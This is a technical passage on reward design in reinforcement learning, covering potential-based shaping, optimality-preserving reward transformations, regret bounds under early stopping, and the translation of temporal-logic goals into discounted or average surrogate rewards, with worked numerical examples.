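The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). With finitely many states Φ is bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to 0 as n grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every path by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the start state. Every policy's return from a given start state changes by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

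One example is a chain of three states with γ = 0.9. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2. In state 2, it can return to state 1 or move to state 3, which ends the process. The true reward is 10 for reaching state 3 and 0 otherwise. The potentials of the three states are 4, 6 and 0.

| Step | True reward | Shaping term | Surrogate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4 | −0.4 |
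| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 6 = −2.4 | −2.4 |
| 2 to 3 | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |

From state 1, going straight to state 3 has a true return of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and a surrogate return of 1.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 5. If the agent turns back once on the way, the true return is 7.29 and the surrogate return is 3.29. Staying in state 1 forever has a true return of 0 and a surrogate return of −4. Each surrogate return is lower than the true return by 4, the potential of state 1.

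The largest reward error in this example is 6, so the closeness bound 2ε/(1 − γ) allows a loss of 120 in a task where the best return is 9. Multiplying all the potentials by 1,000 would multiply the bound by 1,000, but the actual loss would still be 0.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping in a process that never ends (Skalse and Abate, 2023, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ) adds exactly c to each reward. The earlier example of a bonus for entering a room also fits the formula, provided that later penalties cancel the bonus after discounting. If the room has a potential of 10, everywhere else has 0, and γ is 0.9, the agent gets 9 for entering, loses 1 for each step it stays inside and loses 10 for leaving. The discounted total is 0 however long the agent stays.

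Although the ranking stays the same, shaping can make a task much easier to learn. Suppose each state's potential is the best true return from that state, which is 9, 10 and 0 in the chain. The surrogate reward is then 0 for the right action in each state, −0.9 for staying in state 1 and −1.9 for turning back. Even an agent that maximizes only the next reward acts optimally. A designer doesn't know these values in advance but can try to approximate them. Ng and colleagues describe ways to build potentials from the distance to the goal or from a list of subgoals.

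### A bonus that creates a loop

Shaping rewards without this structure can teach the agent to go round in circles. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress. It learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward over and over. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that don't come from a potential.

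The same thing can happen in the three-state chain. Suppose the surrogate adds a bonus of 3 for each move from state 1 to state 2 but no penalty for moving back. Going straight to the goal earns 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Moving back and forth between states 1 and 2 earns the bonus every second step, for a total of 3/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8. The surrogate-optimal agent therefore never reaches the goal, and its true return is 0 instead of 9.

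A smaller bonus of 2 does no harm here, because the loop is worth about 10.5 and the direct route 11, so the agent goes to the goal. But this depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the same bonus makes the loop worth about 100 and the direct route only 11.9.

### Shaping when the transitions are unknown

A designer often has to write the reward before knowing how the environment behaves. Ng and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping, which adds a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is then the only kind guaranteed to preserve optimal policies. Given the states, actions and discount factor, for any shaping term F that doesn't have this form, there are transition probabilities and a true reward R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R.

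The reason is that any other shaping term must favour some choice for no good reason. There are two ways this can happen:

- F gives different amounts for two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state.
- F gives different discounted totals for two routes from one state to another, where the agent then stays.

If neither happens, F must be potential-based. For any fixed state z, we can define the potential Φ(s) as minus the total shaping reward for going directly from s to z and staying there. Then F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every step.

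If either happens, we can construct a task in which F leads the agent to the wrong choice. Suppose the two choices differ by D in total shaping reward, and we give a true reward of D/2 to the one with less shaping reward. That choice is better by D/2 under the true reward but worse by D/2 under the surrogate.

The one-way bonus of 2 was harmless in the original chain at γ = 0.9, but it can be harmful in a different environment. Suppose the agent can go from state 1 to state 3 either directly or through state 2, and the true reward is 1 for going directly and 0 otherwise. The surrogate gives 2 for the detour and 1 for the direct route, so the agent takes the detour and earns a true return of 0.

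Under the theorem, other kinds of shaping may still work in some tasks. Ng and colleagues write that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). A designer who knows the environment can check whether a particular bonus works there.

The theorem also applies only to a term F that stays the same whatever the true reward R is. Doubling R amounts to adding F = R, which usually isn't potential-based, but doubling doesn't change which policies are optimal. This is consistent with the theorem because F changes with R. If we kept this F fixed and chose a different true reward, adding F could make a truly suboptimal policy optimal for the surrogate.

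### Moving reward between next states

When an action has a random outcome, a surrogate can move reward from one possible next state to another. If the expected reward for each action in each state stays the same, so does every policy's return. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*.

Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 either way. A surrogate that gives 101 for x and −99 for y has the same expected reward, 1. The surrogate can also give any reward to a transition that never happens without changing the expected reward.

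But this works only if the probabilities are right. If the action actually leads to x with probability 0.6, its expected surrogate reward is 0.6 × 101 − 0.4 × 99 = 21. Different rewards could produce any other result. For example, rewards of −54 for x and 56 for y also average 1 under equal probabilities, but they average −10 under the new ones.

Skalse and colleagues prove this for any true reward, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any target value for each state-action pair. In every case, some redistribution of the reward is harmless under the first set of probabilities but, wherever the two sets differ, makes the expected rewards under the second set equal the target values. A reward learned in a simulator could therefore be perfect there but give no guarantee in a real environment that behaves slightly differently. This is a risk whenever the training data depend on the reward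 only through its expected value for each action.

A reward that depends only on the state and the action avoids the problem because it leaves nothing to redistribute across next states. Closeness to the true reward also helps. If the surrogate is never wrong by more than ε and the two next-state distributions differ by an L1 distance of d, the new expected reward is off by at most εd. In the example, ε is 100 and d is 0.2, so the bound is 20, which equals the change from 1 to 21. With the same d, a surrogate with an error of at most 0.03 could be off by only 0.006. Closeness can thus protect an agent in a changed environment even when inclusion held only in the original one.

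### Choosing a new value function

Positive scaling, potential-based shaping and redistribution preserve the ranking of all policies, from best to worst. Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

Inclusion needs much less than this, because the ranking of suboptimal policies doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most general way to keep the same optimal policies, which Skalse and colleagues call an *optimality-preserving transformation*. It works like this:

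1. Pick any number Ψ(s) for each state. This will be the best surrogate return from that state.
2. For each truly optimal action, set the expected surrogate reward to Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)], where E[Ψ(s′)] is the expected value of Ψ at the next state.
3. For every other action, set the expected surrogate reward to anything strictly below that formula's value for the action.

In every state s, the highest value of expected surrogate reward plus γE[Ψ(s′)] over all actions is then Ψ(s), and only the truly optimal actions reach it. Ψ therefore satisfies the surrogate's Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is the surrogate's optimal value function, the best achievable return from each state. So the surrogate has the same optimal actions as the true reward. Conversely, if a surrogate has the same optimal actions as the true reward, its optimal value function can serve as Ψ. The recipe therefore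 produces exactly the rewards that have the same optimal policies as the true reward.

In the three-state chain, let Ψ be −5, 3 and 0 in states 1, 2 and 3. The optimal move from state 1 to state 2 must then have a reward of −5 − 0.9 × 3 = −7.7, and the optimal move from state 2 to state 3 must have a reward of 3. Staying in state 1 can have any reward below −0.5, and moving back from state 2 to state 1 can have any reward below 7.5. Let these two rewards be −1 and 7.

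Going straight to the goal is still the best policy under this surrogate, even though its rewards for individual steps look terrible. It gives −7.7 for moving towards the goal but −1 for staying put, and it gives more for turning back than for reaching the goal. Over the long run, going straight to the goal earns −7.7 + 0.9 × 3 = −5, going back and forth earns about −7.4, and staying put earns −10. The surrogate therefore ranks going back and forth above staying put, although both earn 0 under the true reward.

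This recipe shows that two rewards can have very little in common and still produce the same optimal behaviour. It isn't a practical way to design a reward, because it requires knowing the optimal actions in advance.

### What the designer has to know

| Change to the reward | What the designer must know | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Nothing | The ranking of all policies |
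| Add a constant | That the process never ends early | The ranking of all policies |
| Potential-based shaping | The discount factor | The ranking of all policies |
| Redistribution between next states | The transition probabilities | The return of every policy |
| New value function | The transition probabilities, the discount factor and the optimal actions | Only the set of optimal policies |

Potential-based shaping is safe for any transition probabilities, but only if the surrogate and the agent use the same discount factor γ. A common mistake is to omit γ from the shaping term and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose we do this in the chain with potentials of 0, 30 and 0, while the agent still discounts by 0.9. The agent earns 30 by moving from state 1 to state 2, loses 30 by turning back, and earns 10 − 30 = −20 by reaching the goal. The direct route is then worth 30 − 0.9 × 20 = 12. Going back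 and forth forever is worth (30 − 0.9 × 30)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8, because the agent gains each 30 one step before losing it. With the correct formula, the loop would be worth 0 and the direct route 9.

If outcomes are random and the reward can depend only on the state and action, it can't use Φ(s′) directly. The designer has to use the expected value of Φ(s′) instead, and therefore also needs the transition probabilities.

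### Moving to another discount factor

Sometimes the discount factor used in training differs from the one in the designer's objective. Keeping the reward the same may then change the optimal policies, since a larger discount factor gives more weight to later rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, show that some other reward always restores them. Suppose the true reward R(s) depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the best true return from s at the original discount factor γ. For any new discount factor γ* between 0 and 1, define

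R′(s) = V(s) − γ* · max E[V(s′)],

where the maximum is over the actions available in s. At γ*, R′ has exactly the same optimal policies that R had at γ.

The proof uses the Bellman equation again. Moving γ* · max E[V(s′)] to the other side shows that V is the optimal value function for R′ at γ*. Neither reward depends on the action, so for both R at γ and R′ at γ*, an action is optimal exactly when it maximises E[V(s′)].

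The construction doesn't preserve the ranking of the other policies. Suppose an agent starts in state S and can go to E or M, and from M it can go to G or B. The process ends after G, B or E. The true rewards are 8 in G, 5 in B, 2 in E and 0 in S and M. The discount factor changes from 0.5 to 0.9. V(S) is 2 and V(M) is 4, so R′(S) = 2 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.6 and R′(M) = 4 − 0.9 × 8 = −3.2. The other rewards stay the same.

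| Route | Return with R at γ = 0.5 | Return with R′ at γ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| S, M, G | 2 | 2 |
| S, M, B | 1.25 | −0.43 |
| S, E | 1 | 0.2 |

The best route and its return are the same, but the second and third have swapped places. This follows from the *performance difference lemma*, another exercise in the University of Washington homework. The lemma implies that a policy's regret is the discounted sum of the losses from its mistakes, where each loss is the return the agent would give up by making that mistake once and then acting optimally. Turner and colleagues' construction multiplies every loss by the same number, γ*/γ, which is 1.8 here, but it also discounts later mistakes by γ* instead of γ. Going to E is an early mistake with a loss of 1, and going to B is a later mistake with a loss of 1.5. At γ = 0.5, discounting reduces the later loss to 0.75, so going to B has the smaller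 regret. At 0.9, the regrets are 1.8 for E and 2.43 for B.

The swap makes no difference to an agent that finds an optimal policy, but it could matter for one that stops before finding one. Computing R′ requires V, so anyone who can compute it has already solved the original task. Turner and colleagues use the construction to show that if some reward makes a particular pattern of state visits uniquely optimal at one discount factor, then for every other discount factor between 0 and 1, some reward does the same.

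### Ties

A surrogate R̂ that gives the same reward for everything makes every policy optimal, even the worst one under the true reward R, as long as the process never ends early. Opt(R) ⊆ Opt(R̂) then holds but Opt(R̂) ⊆ Opt(R) doesn't, and only the second inclusion guarantees that the agent behaves well.

Less extreme ties can cause the same problem. In the one-state example, where actions a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, suppose the surrogate rounds each reward to the nearest whole number, so a and b both get 1. Always taking a is still optimal for the surrogate, but so is always taking b, which has a true regret of 0.5.

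However, a surrogate can safely break ties in the true reward. If a and b both had a true reward of 1, a surrogate that gave 1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c would rule out some truly optimal policies, but the only one left would still be truly optimal. The recipe with Ψ can therefore be relaxed to require only that, in each state, at least one truly optimal action reaches the value Ψ(s) and no suboptimal action does. The other truly optimal actions can have lower values. This relaxed version describes every surrogate for which inclusion holds.

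The direction of inclusion matters in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. If the observed policy only has to be optimal for the inferred reward, a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, but it gives no guidance. Skalse and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so any action the demonstrator never takes must be suboptimal. This is a strong assumption, but they point out that violating it does little harm to an agent trained on the inferred reward. If the demonstrator is optimal but never takes some of the optimal actions, the inferred reward treats those actions as suboptimal. It doesn't make any suboptimal action optimal, so every policy that is optimal for the inferred reward is still truly optimal.

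## What if training stops short of the surrogate's optimum?

Most of the guarantees so far concern a policy that is exactly optimal for the surrogate. Training usually stops earlier, at a policy whose surrogate return is some amount δ below the best achievable. Many policies can have the same surrogate regret and very different true returns, so a cautious designer looks at the worst of them. Let

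W(δ) = the largest true regret of any policy whose surrogate regret is at most δ.

The graph of W is the *worst-case regret curve*. It never falls as δ grows, because a larger δ admits more policies.

### Both arguments on one scale

Each of the earlier guarantees constrains this curve in a different way:

- Inclusion of optimal policies means that W(0) = 0. It puts no limit on the curve at any other δ.
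- If the two rewards differ by at most ε everywhere, then W(δ) ≤ δ + 2ε/(1 − γ). The curve may start above 0.
- Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so W(δ) = δ.
- Multiplying the true reward by a positive number c multiplies every regret by c, so W(δ) = δ/c.

The last two formulas hold until the curve reaches the regret of the worst policy, where it levels off.

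In the one-state example, where a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, Surrogate 4 gives 1, 0.5 and 0.999. Only the reward for b differs from the earlier surrogate that satisfied inclusion but let an agent lose all its true return. As with that surrogate, always taking c falls just 0.01 short of Surrogate 4's optimum but loses all 10 units of true return. An agent that takes c at random one time in ten, and a otherwise, has a surrogate regret of 0.001 and a true regret of 1.

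| Surrogate | Rewards for a, b, c | W(0) | W(0.001) | W(0.01) | W(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 95, 0 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.97, 0.98, 0 | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.51 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 1, 0.95, 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 1, 0.5, 0.999 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If training can only get within 0.01 of the surrogate's optimum, Surrogate 2 gives a better guarantee than Surrogate 4, even though Surrogate 4 has the right optimum and Surrogate 2 does not.

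### How steep the curve can be

In a finite problem, inclusion does imply that W(δ) ≤ Kδ for some constant K. To see why, we can write W(δ) as a linear programme, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are the discounted visit counts d(s, a), none of them negative. We maximise the true regret subject to two conditions:

- For each state, the total visits equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected visits that lead there.
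- The surrogate return is at least the best achievable surrogate return minus δ.

The first condition describes the polytope of occupancy measures, whose corners come from deterministic policies. Every policy's visit counts are a weighted average of those corners. Return is linear in visit counts, so the policy's true and surrogate regrets are the same weighted average of the regrets at the corners. Let K be the largest ratio of true regret to surrogate regret among the corners with positive surrogate regret. At the other corners, surrogate regret is 0, so by inclusion true regret is also 0. True regret is therefore at most K times surrogate regret at every corner, and averaging extends this bound to every policy.

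The bound is exact for small δ, because we can mix an optimal policy with the corner that has the largest ratio. Mixing also makes the curve concave, so it is steepest at δ = 0, where each unit of shortfall can reduce the true reward the most.

For Surrogate 4, always taking b has a true regret of 0.5 and a surrogate regret of 5, a ratio of 0.1. Always taking c has a true regret of 10 and a surrogate regret of 0.01, so K is 1,000. A large K can also come from units alone, since a surrogate equal to the true reward divided by 1,000 has the same K. Surrogate 4's large K is a real problem because its returns are on the same scale as the true ones.

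We can also bound K one action at a time. By the performance difference lemma, a policy's regret is the discounted sum of the losses from its individual mistakes. How often a policy makes each mistake doesn't depend on which reward we use to evaluate it, so K is at most the largest ratio of true loss to surrogate loss over all suboptimal actions.

In the three-state chain, one surrogate gave −7.7 for moving towards the goal and −1 for staying put. Staying in state 1 has a true loss of 0.9, and turning back from state 2 has a true loss of 1.9. Both have a surrogate loss of 0.5, so K, the largest ratio of true loss to surrogate loss, is 3.8. A policy that goes back and forth forever reaches this ratio, with a true regret of 9 and a surrogate regret of about 2.37. This strange-looking reward therefore tolerates early stopping far better than Surrogate 4, which gives exactly the right reward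 for the best action. But the recipe that produced it requires only that each suboptimal action have a positive surrogate loss. If we shrink both surrogate losses from 0.5 to 0.0005, inclusion still holds and K rises to 3,800.

Closeness can limit K. Write B for 2ε/(1 − γ), and let g be the gap in true return between the best deterministic policies and the next best. If B < g, inclusion holds, as the gap condition showed. Every suboptimal deterministic policy then has a true regret of at least g and a surrogate regret at most B smaller than its true regret. Hence

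K ≤ g/(g − B).

In the one-state example, g is 0.5. A surrogate with rewards of 0.98, 0.97 and 0 has ε = 0.02 and B = 0.4, so K is at most 5. Always taking b reaches this bound, since its true regret of 0.5 is 5 times its surrogate regret of 0.1. As ε approaches 0.025, where the gap condition fails, the bound on K grows without limit.

A parallel result holds in classification, where a program learns by minimising a surrogate loss that is easier to optimise than the number of mistakes. Suppose the surrogate loss is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, and driving its regret to zero also drives the true regret to zero. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (2021) proves that the true regret is then at most a constant times the surrogate regret. The constant is again a maximum over finitely many corners. This linear bound can fail for curved losses. *An Embedding Framework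 for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022) cites a result that the relation is quadratic for sufficiently curved surrogates, so reducing the true regret by a factor of 10 may require reducing the surrogate regret by a factor of 100.

### Goals written as logical rules

The linear bound requires the true objective to be a discounted sum of rewards. Designers of robots and control systems often want something else, such as "eventually reach the goal" (a *reachability* rule) or "never enter a bad state" (a *safety* rule). *Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, is a formal language for such rules. It combines statements about the current state with operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always", so it can also express "keep returning to the charger forever".

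The value of a policy is now the probability that an infinite run of the policy satisfies the rule. True regret is the highest achievable probability minus the policy's probability. But most learning algorithms need a reward at each step, so the designer compiles the rule into a surrogate reward.

The obvious surrogate for reachability gives a reward of 1 on arrival at the goal and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent starts by choosing between two routes. On the slow route, it has a 0.01 chance of arriving at each step until it does, so it eventually arrives with probability 1. The other route takes it to the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. The slow route is better because its probability of reaching the goal is higher by 0.1.

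With discounting, the gamble is worth 0.9. If the slow route's chance per step is p, its discounted return is

p + γ(1 − p)p + γ²(1 − p)²p + … = p/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

For p = 0.01, this exceeds 0.9 only if γ is above about 0.9989, and for p = 0.001, only if γ is above about 0.99989.

| γ | Slow route, p = 0.01 | Slow route, p = 0.001 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.091 | 0.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.910 | 0.500 | 0.9 |
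| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.9 |

A designer who doesn't know p can't tell whether a given γ is high enough. Even a γ just above the threshold isn't much help when training stops short of the optimum. At γ = 0.999 and p = 0.01, the surrogate's optimum is right, but the gamble has a surrogate regret of only 0.01, about a tenth of its true regret.

### No discounted reward works for every environment

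A better-designed reward doesn't solve this problem. Alur and colleagues call a translation *optimality-preserving* if it uses only the states, the actions and the rule, and inclusion holds whatever the transition probabilities are. They prove that no such translation from reachability to discounted reward exists, even if the reward can depend on the agent's whole history.

The proof starts with a choice between two actions. The first leads straight to the goal, and the second leads to a waiting state.

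1. Suppose the agent can never leave the waiting state. Only the first action satisfies the rule, so the surrogate must give it a higher return, by some margin.
2. Now let the agent move from the waiting state to the goal with a tiny probability at each step. The second action now reaches the goal with certainty, but usually so late that discounting leaves its return almost unchanged.
3. Finally, let the first action fail with a tiny probability. This hardly changes its return either, so the surrogate still ranks it first. But only the second action is now sure to reach the goal.

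Any discounted reward that is right in the original environment is therefore wrong in some nearby one. Alur and colleagues note that a small change to the proof gives the same result for safety.

They then let the designer change the environment as well as the reward. In a *sampling-based reduction*, the agent trains in a modified process with its own states and actions, and a fixed rule converts its policy back into one for the original process. The designer still doesn't know the original transition probabilities, so the modified process must be able to run using the original as a black box. Each step of the modified process takes at most one step of the original, and the chance that it takes one can't depend on the unknown probabilities.

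The simplest use of this freedom is to add memory. A *reward machine* is a device with finitely many internal states that tracks the agent's history and sets the reward accordingly. If the modified state includes both the environment's state and the machine's, an ordinary learning algorithm can handle the history-dependent reward.

A less obvious use is to turn several discount factors into one. If the discount factor γ(s) varies by state, the designer can use the largest value, γ_max, throughout and end the process in state s with probability 1 − γ(s)/γ_max. If the designer also multiplies each reward by γ_max/γ(s), every policy's return stays the same.

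### Why no reduction to discounted reward is robust

A reduction is robust if, in every environment, the curve W(δ) shrinks to 0 as δ does. Inclusion guarantees this for discounted rewards in a finite process, but not for logical rules.

Suppose an agent in a safe room can stay or leave, and leaving takes it to a bad state forever. The surrogate gives 1 for each step that starts in the room, with γ = 0.9. The only optimal policy is to stay forever, so inclusion holds. But an agent that stays for 100 steps and then leaves has a surrogate regret of 0.9¹⁰¹/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.00024, because the step on which it leaves also starts in the room. Its true regret is 1, because it is certain to break the rule. The agent can make its surrogate regret as small as we like by waiting longer before leaving, but its true regret stays at 1. The curve therefore jumps from 0 at δ = 0 to 1 at every positive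 δ.

We could avoid the jump by allowing only deterministic policies without memory. There are finitely many of these, so a small enough surrogate regret would rule out every suboptimal one. The designer would still need to know how small the regret must be, which depends on the transition probabilities.

Alur and colleagues' proof that no sampling-based reduction is robust relies on a difference between discounted reward and safety rules. By the simulation lemma, a policy that is optimal for discounted reward in a slightly wrong model is close to optimal in the real process. This isn't true of safety rules. Suppose staying in a room is always safe and leaving always leads to disaster. If we change the probabilities slightly, so that staying fails with probability 0.001 per step and leaving reaches permanent safety with probability 0.001, then staying forever is certain to fail eventually.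 Leaving is now optimal, with a success probability of 0.001, but in the original environment it always fails.

Now suppose a robust reduction to discounted reward existed. It can't use the transition probabilities, so it would produce the same surrogate task for both environments, except for slightly different transition probabilities. Take an optimal policy for the surrogate task in the changed environment. Two things follow:

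- A robust reduction also preserves optimal policies, so this policy must correspond to leaving the room.
- Discounted reward tolerates small errors in the model, so the policy must also be nearly optimal for the surrogate task in the original environment. By robustness it must then correspond to a nearly safe policy there.

Leaving the room is never safe in the original environment, so these two conclusions contradict each other. The argument rules out any target objective that tolerates small model errors and has an optimal policy. Alur and colleagues extend the result to reachability, and to reductions that take up to a fixed number of original steps per modified step. They leave open whether a reduction without such a limit could be robust, but point out that a single step of the modified process might then take arbitrarily long to simulate.

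Dropping rewards and learning the rule directly doesn't remove the difficulty either. Alur and colleagues prove that when an algorithm learns near-optimal policies for safety rules, any limit on its number of bad attempts must depend on the transition probabilities. Suppose one room is perfectly safe and another fails with probability 0.0001 per step. After 1,000 steps in the risky room, an agent has about a 90 per cent chance of having seen no failure, in which case it can't tell which room is which. No policy does well both in this problem and in the version with the rooms swapped, and for any fixed number of observations we can choose a failure probability so small that the agent will probably see no failures.

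### Two discount factors

In practice, designers use surrogates that are right when their parameters are close enough to a limit. They first translate the LTL rule into an automaton, a finite-state device that reads what is true at each step. A run satisfies the rule if it visits the automaton's *accepting* states infinitely often. The agent then trains in the *product process*, whose states combine the environment's state with the automaton's.

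The combined state has to contain enough memory. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*, give an example in which a robot at a hub must visit two places repeatedly. With one common type of automaton, the combined state at the hub doesn't record which place comes next, so a deterministic policy always goes to the same one. Cai and colleagues fix this by adding to the state a record of the places the robot hasn't yet visited in the current round.

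Giving a fixed reward at accepting states with a single discount factor can favour the wrong policy, much as in the slow-route example. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, examine a widely used alternative with two discount factors, γ_B and γ:

- In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B.
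- In any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is larger than γ_B and at most 1.

If γ is 1, waiting between accepting states doesn't reduce the return, so a run that visits them infinitely often has a return of (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. In the earlier example, if the goal is an accepting state where the agent stays, the slow route then has a return of 1 and the gamble has a return of 0.9.

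The remaining error comes from runs that visit accepting states for a while and then stop. Such a run breaks the rule, but with γ = 1 and ten accepting visits it earns 1 − γ_B¹⁰. This is 0.65 for γ_B = 0.9, 0.10 for γ_B = 0.99 and 0.01 for γ_B = 0.999. For every environment and rule, some setting close enough to 1 makes the surrogate's optimum correct, but Alur and colleagues point out that how close depends on the transition probabilities. Cai and colleagues claim that, with appropriate reward and discount functions, any method that maximises the discounted return is guaranteed to find the policy most likely to satisfy the rule. Because the right setting depends on the transition probabilities, choosing those functions requires some knowledge of the environment.

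Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, try to say what knowledge is enough. In their version the reward at an accepting state is at most U, which plays the role of 1 − γ_B. They suggest

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + D),

where C is the expected number of accepting visits before the agent gets trapped in a part of the process with no accepting states, D is the expected number of non-accepting states it visits before settling into a part that satisfies the rule, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits once it is there. If the designer knows the number of states |S| and the smallest non-zero transition probability p_min, then C and D are at most |S|/p_min and N is at most |S|. With 100 states and a smallest probability of 0.01, this gives U = 0.0001 and γ ≈ 0.999999, so the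 agent has to learn from tiny rewards over an extremely long horizon.

Even so, U = 1/C can be too large. Suppose one action leads through ten accepting states to a dead end, while another satisfies the rule with probability 0.5 and otherwise goes straight to a dead end. Then C is 10 and U is 0.1. If every accepting visit earns 0.1, the first action earns 0.65 and the second at most 0.5, so the agent picks the action that never satisfies the rule. With U = 0.01, the first action earns only 0.10. In their theorem, Shao and Kwiatkowska claim only that suitable values of U and γ exist, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates the theorem with an added assumption.

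In one of their grid-world experiments, some accepting states near the start are easy to find but lead to a dead end, while the best policy has to pass through a gate that opens at random. They repeated each experiment 100 times and used a model checker to compute the exact probability that the learned policy satisfies the rule. The agent learned the best policy with U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, but failed when they raised U to 0.5 or lowered γ to 0.9. Using U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995 did no harm, so in this small task it was safer to set U too low or γ too high than the reverse.

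### When the equation has more than one solution

Setting γ to exactly 1 removes one source of error but creates a computational problem. Learning algorithms usually find a policy's return by solving the Bellman equation, which sets each state's value to its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This equation has only one solution when every state is discounted, but it may have more when γ is 1.

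Xuan and colleagues give an example with three states where this fails. From the start state, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. The accepting state has a value of 1. For the non-accepting state, the equation is V = 0 + 1 × V, which holds for any number. If an algorithm settles on V = 2, the agent chooses that state and breaks the rule. The surrogate reward itself is fine, since the actual return from the non-accepting state is 0.

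They prove that with γ = 1 the correct values are the only solution if we also require a value of 0 in every set of states that the agent never leaves and that contains no accepting state. An algorithm that doesn't know the environment can't easily identify those sets, but it may not need to. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, show that if the transition probabilities for a policy are known and every value starts at 0, repeatedly applying the equation keeps the values in those sets at 0 and makes all the others converge to the correct ones.

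The guaranteed rate can be very slow, though. Let n be the number of non-accepting states outside those sets, and p the smallest non-zero transition probability. Every n + 1 updates, the bound on the error shrinks by a factor of

1 − (1 − γ_B)pⁿ.

With γ_B = 0.99, p = 0.1 and n = 5, halving the error bound takes about 42 million updates, though the actual error may shrink much faster. Even at convergence, the learned values are correct only for the surrogate reward, so γ_B still has to be close enough to 1 for the environment.

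### Rewarding the long-run average

The agent can instead maximise the long-run average reward per step, without discounting. For reachability, it gets 1 for every step after it reaches the goal. The slow route then has an average reward of 1 and the gamble 0.9, whatever p is, because a finite delay does not affect the long-run average. For safety, the agent gets 1 per step until it enters a bad state and 0 from then on, so leaving the safe room after 100 steps earns an average of 0. In both cases, every policy's average reward equals its probability of satisfying the rule, and W(δ) = δ.

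Other rules are harder, such as visiting a charger infinitely often. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at the charger and has two actions. The first leads to a visit every 100 steps, forever. The second leads, with equal probability, to staying at the charger forever or never reaching it. The first satisfies the rule with certainty but has an average reward of 0.01. The second satisfies it with probability 0.5 but has an average reward of 0.5, so maximizing average reward selects the action less likely to satisfy the rule. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine whose only input is whether the agent is at the charger can avoid such errors in every environment. They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could.

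*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a reward machine can turn any ω-regular rule, including any rule LTL can express, into a long-run average reward whose optimal policies are also optimal for the rule. The machine needs memory. For example, if a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, a reward that depends only on the current step gives the same long-run average for one visit as for none.

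The construction looks for parts of the product process where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the rule by taking one prescribed action in each state. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step while it is in such a part and follows the prescribed actions, and the reward stops if it deviates.

The prescribed actions prevent a loophole. Suppose the agent has to visit state 2 infinitely often, and in state 1 it can either stay or go to state 2 and come back. Both states belong to a part of the process where the agent can satisfy the rule. If it received 1 for every step spent in that part, regardless of its actions, it could stay in state 1 forever and earn the maximum without ever visiting state 2.

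Which parts qualify depends on which transitions are possible, which the designer doesn't know in advance. The machine therefore records every transition the agent has seen and uses this record to determine which parts qualify. An agent that has lost its reward by deviating can regain it by discovering a new transition.

Two facts make the translation work:

- No policy's average reward exceeds its probability of satisfying the rule.
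- For every policy, some policy has an average reward at least as high as the first one's probability of satisfying the rule.

Together they imply that the best average reward equals the best probability of satisfying the rule. So if a policy's average reward is δ below the best, its probability of satisfying the rule is at most δ below the best, which means W(δ) ≤ δ in every environment. Stopping short of the surrogate's optimum does no more harm here than with potential-based shaping.

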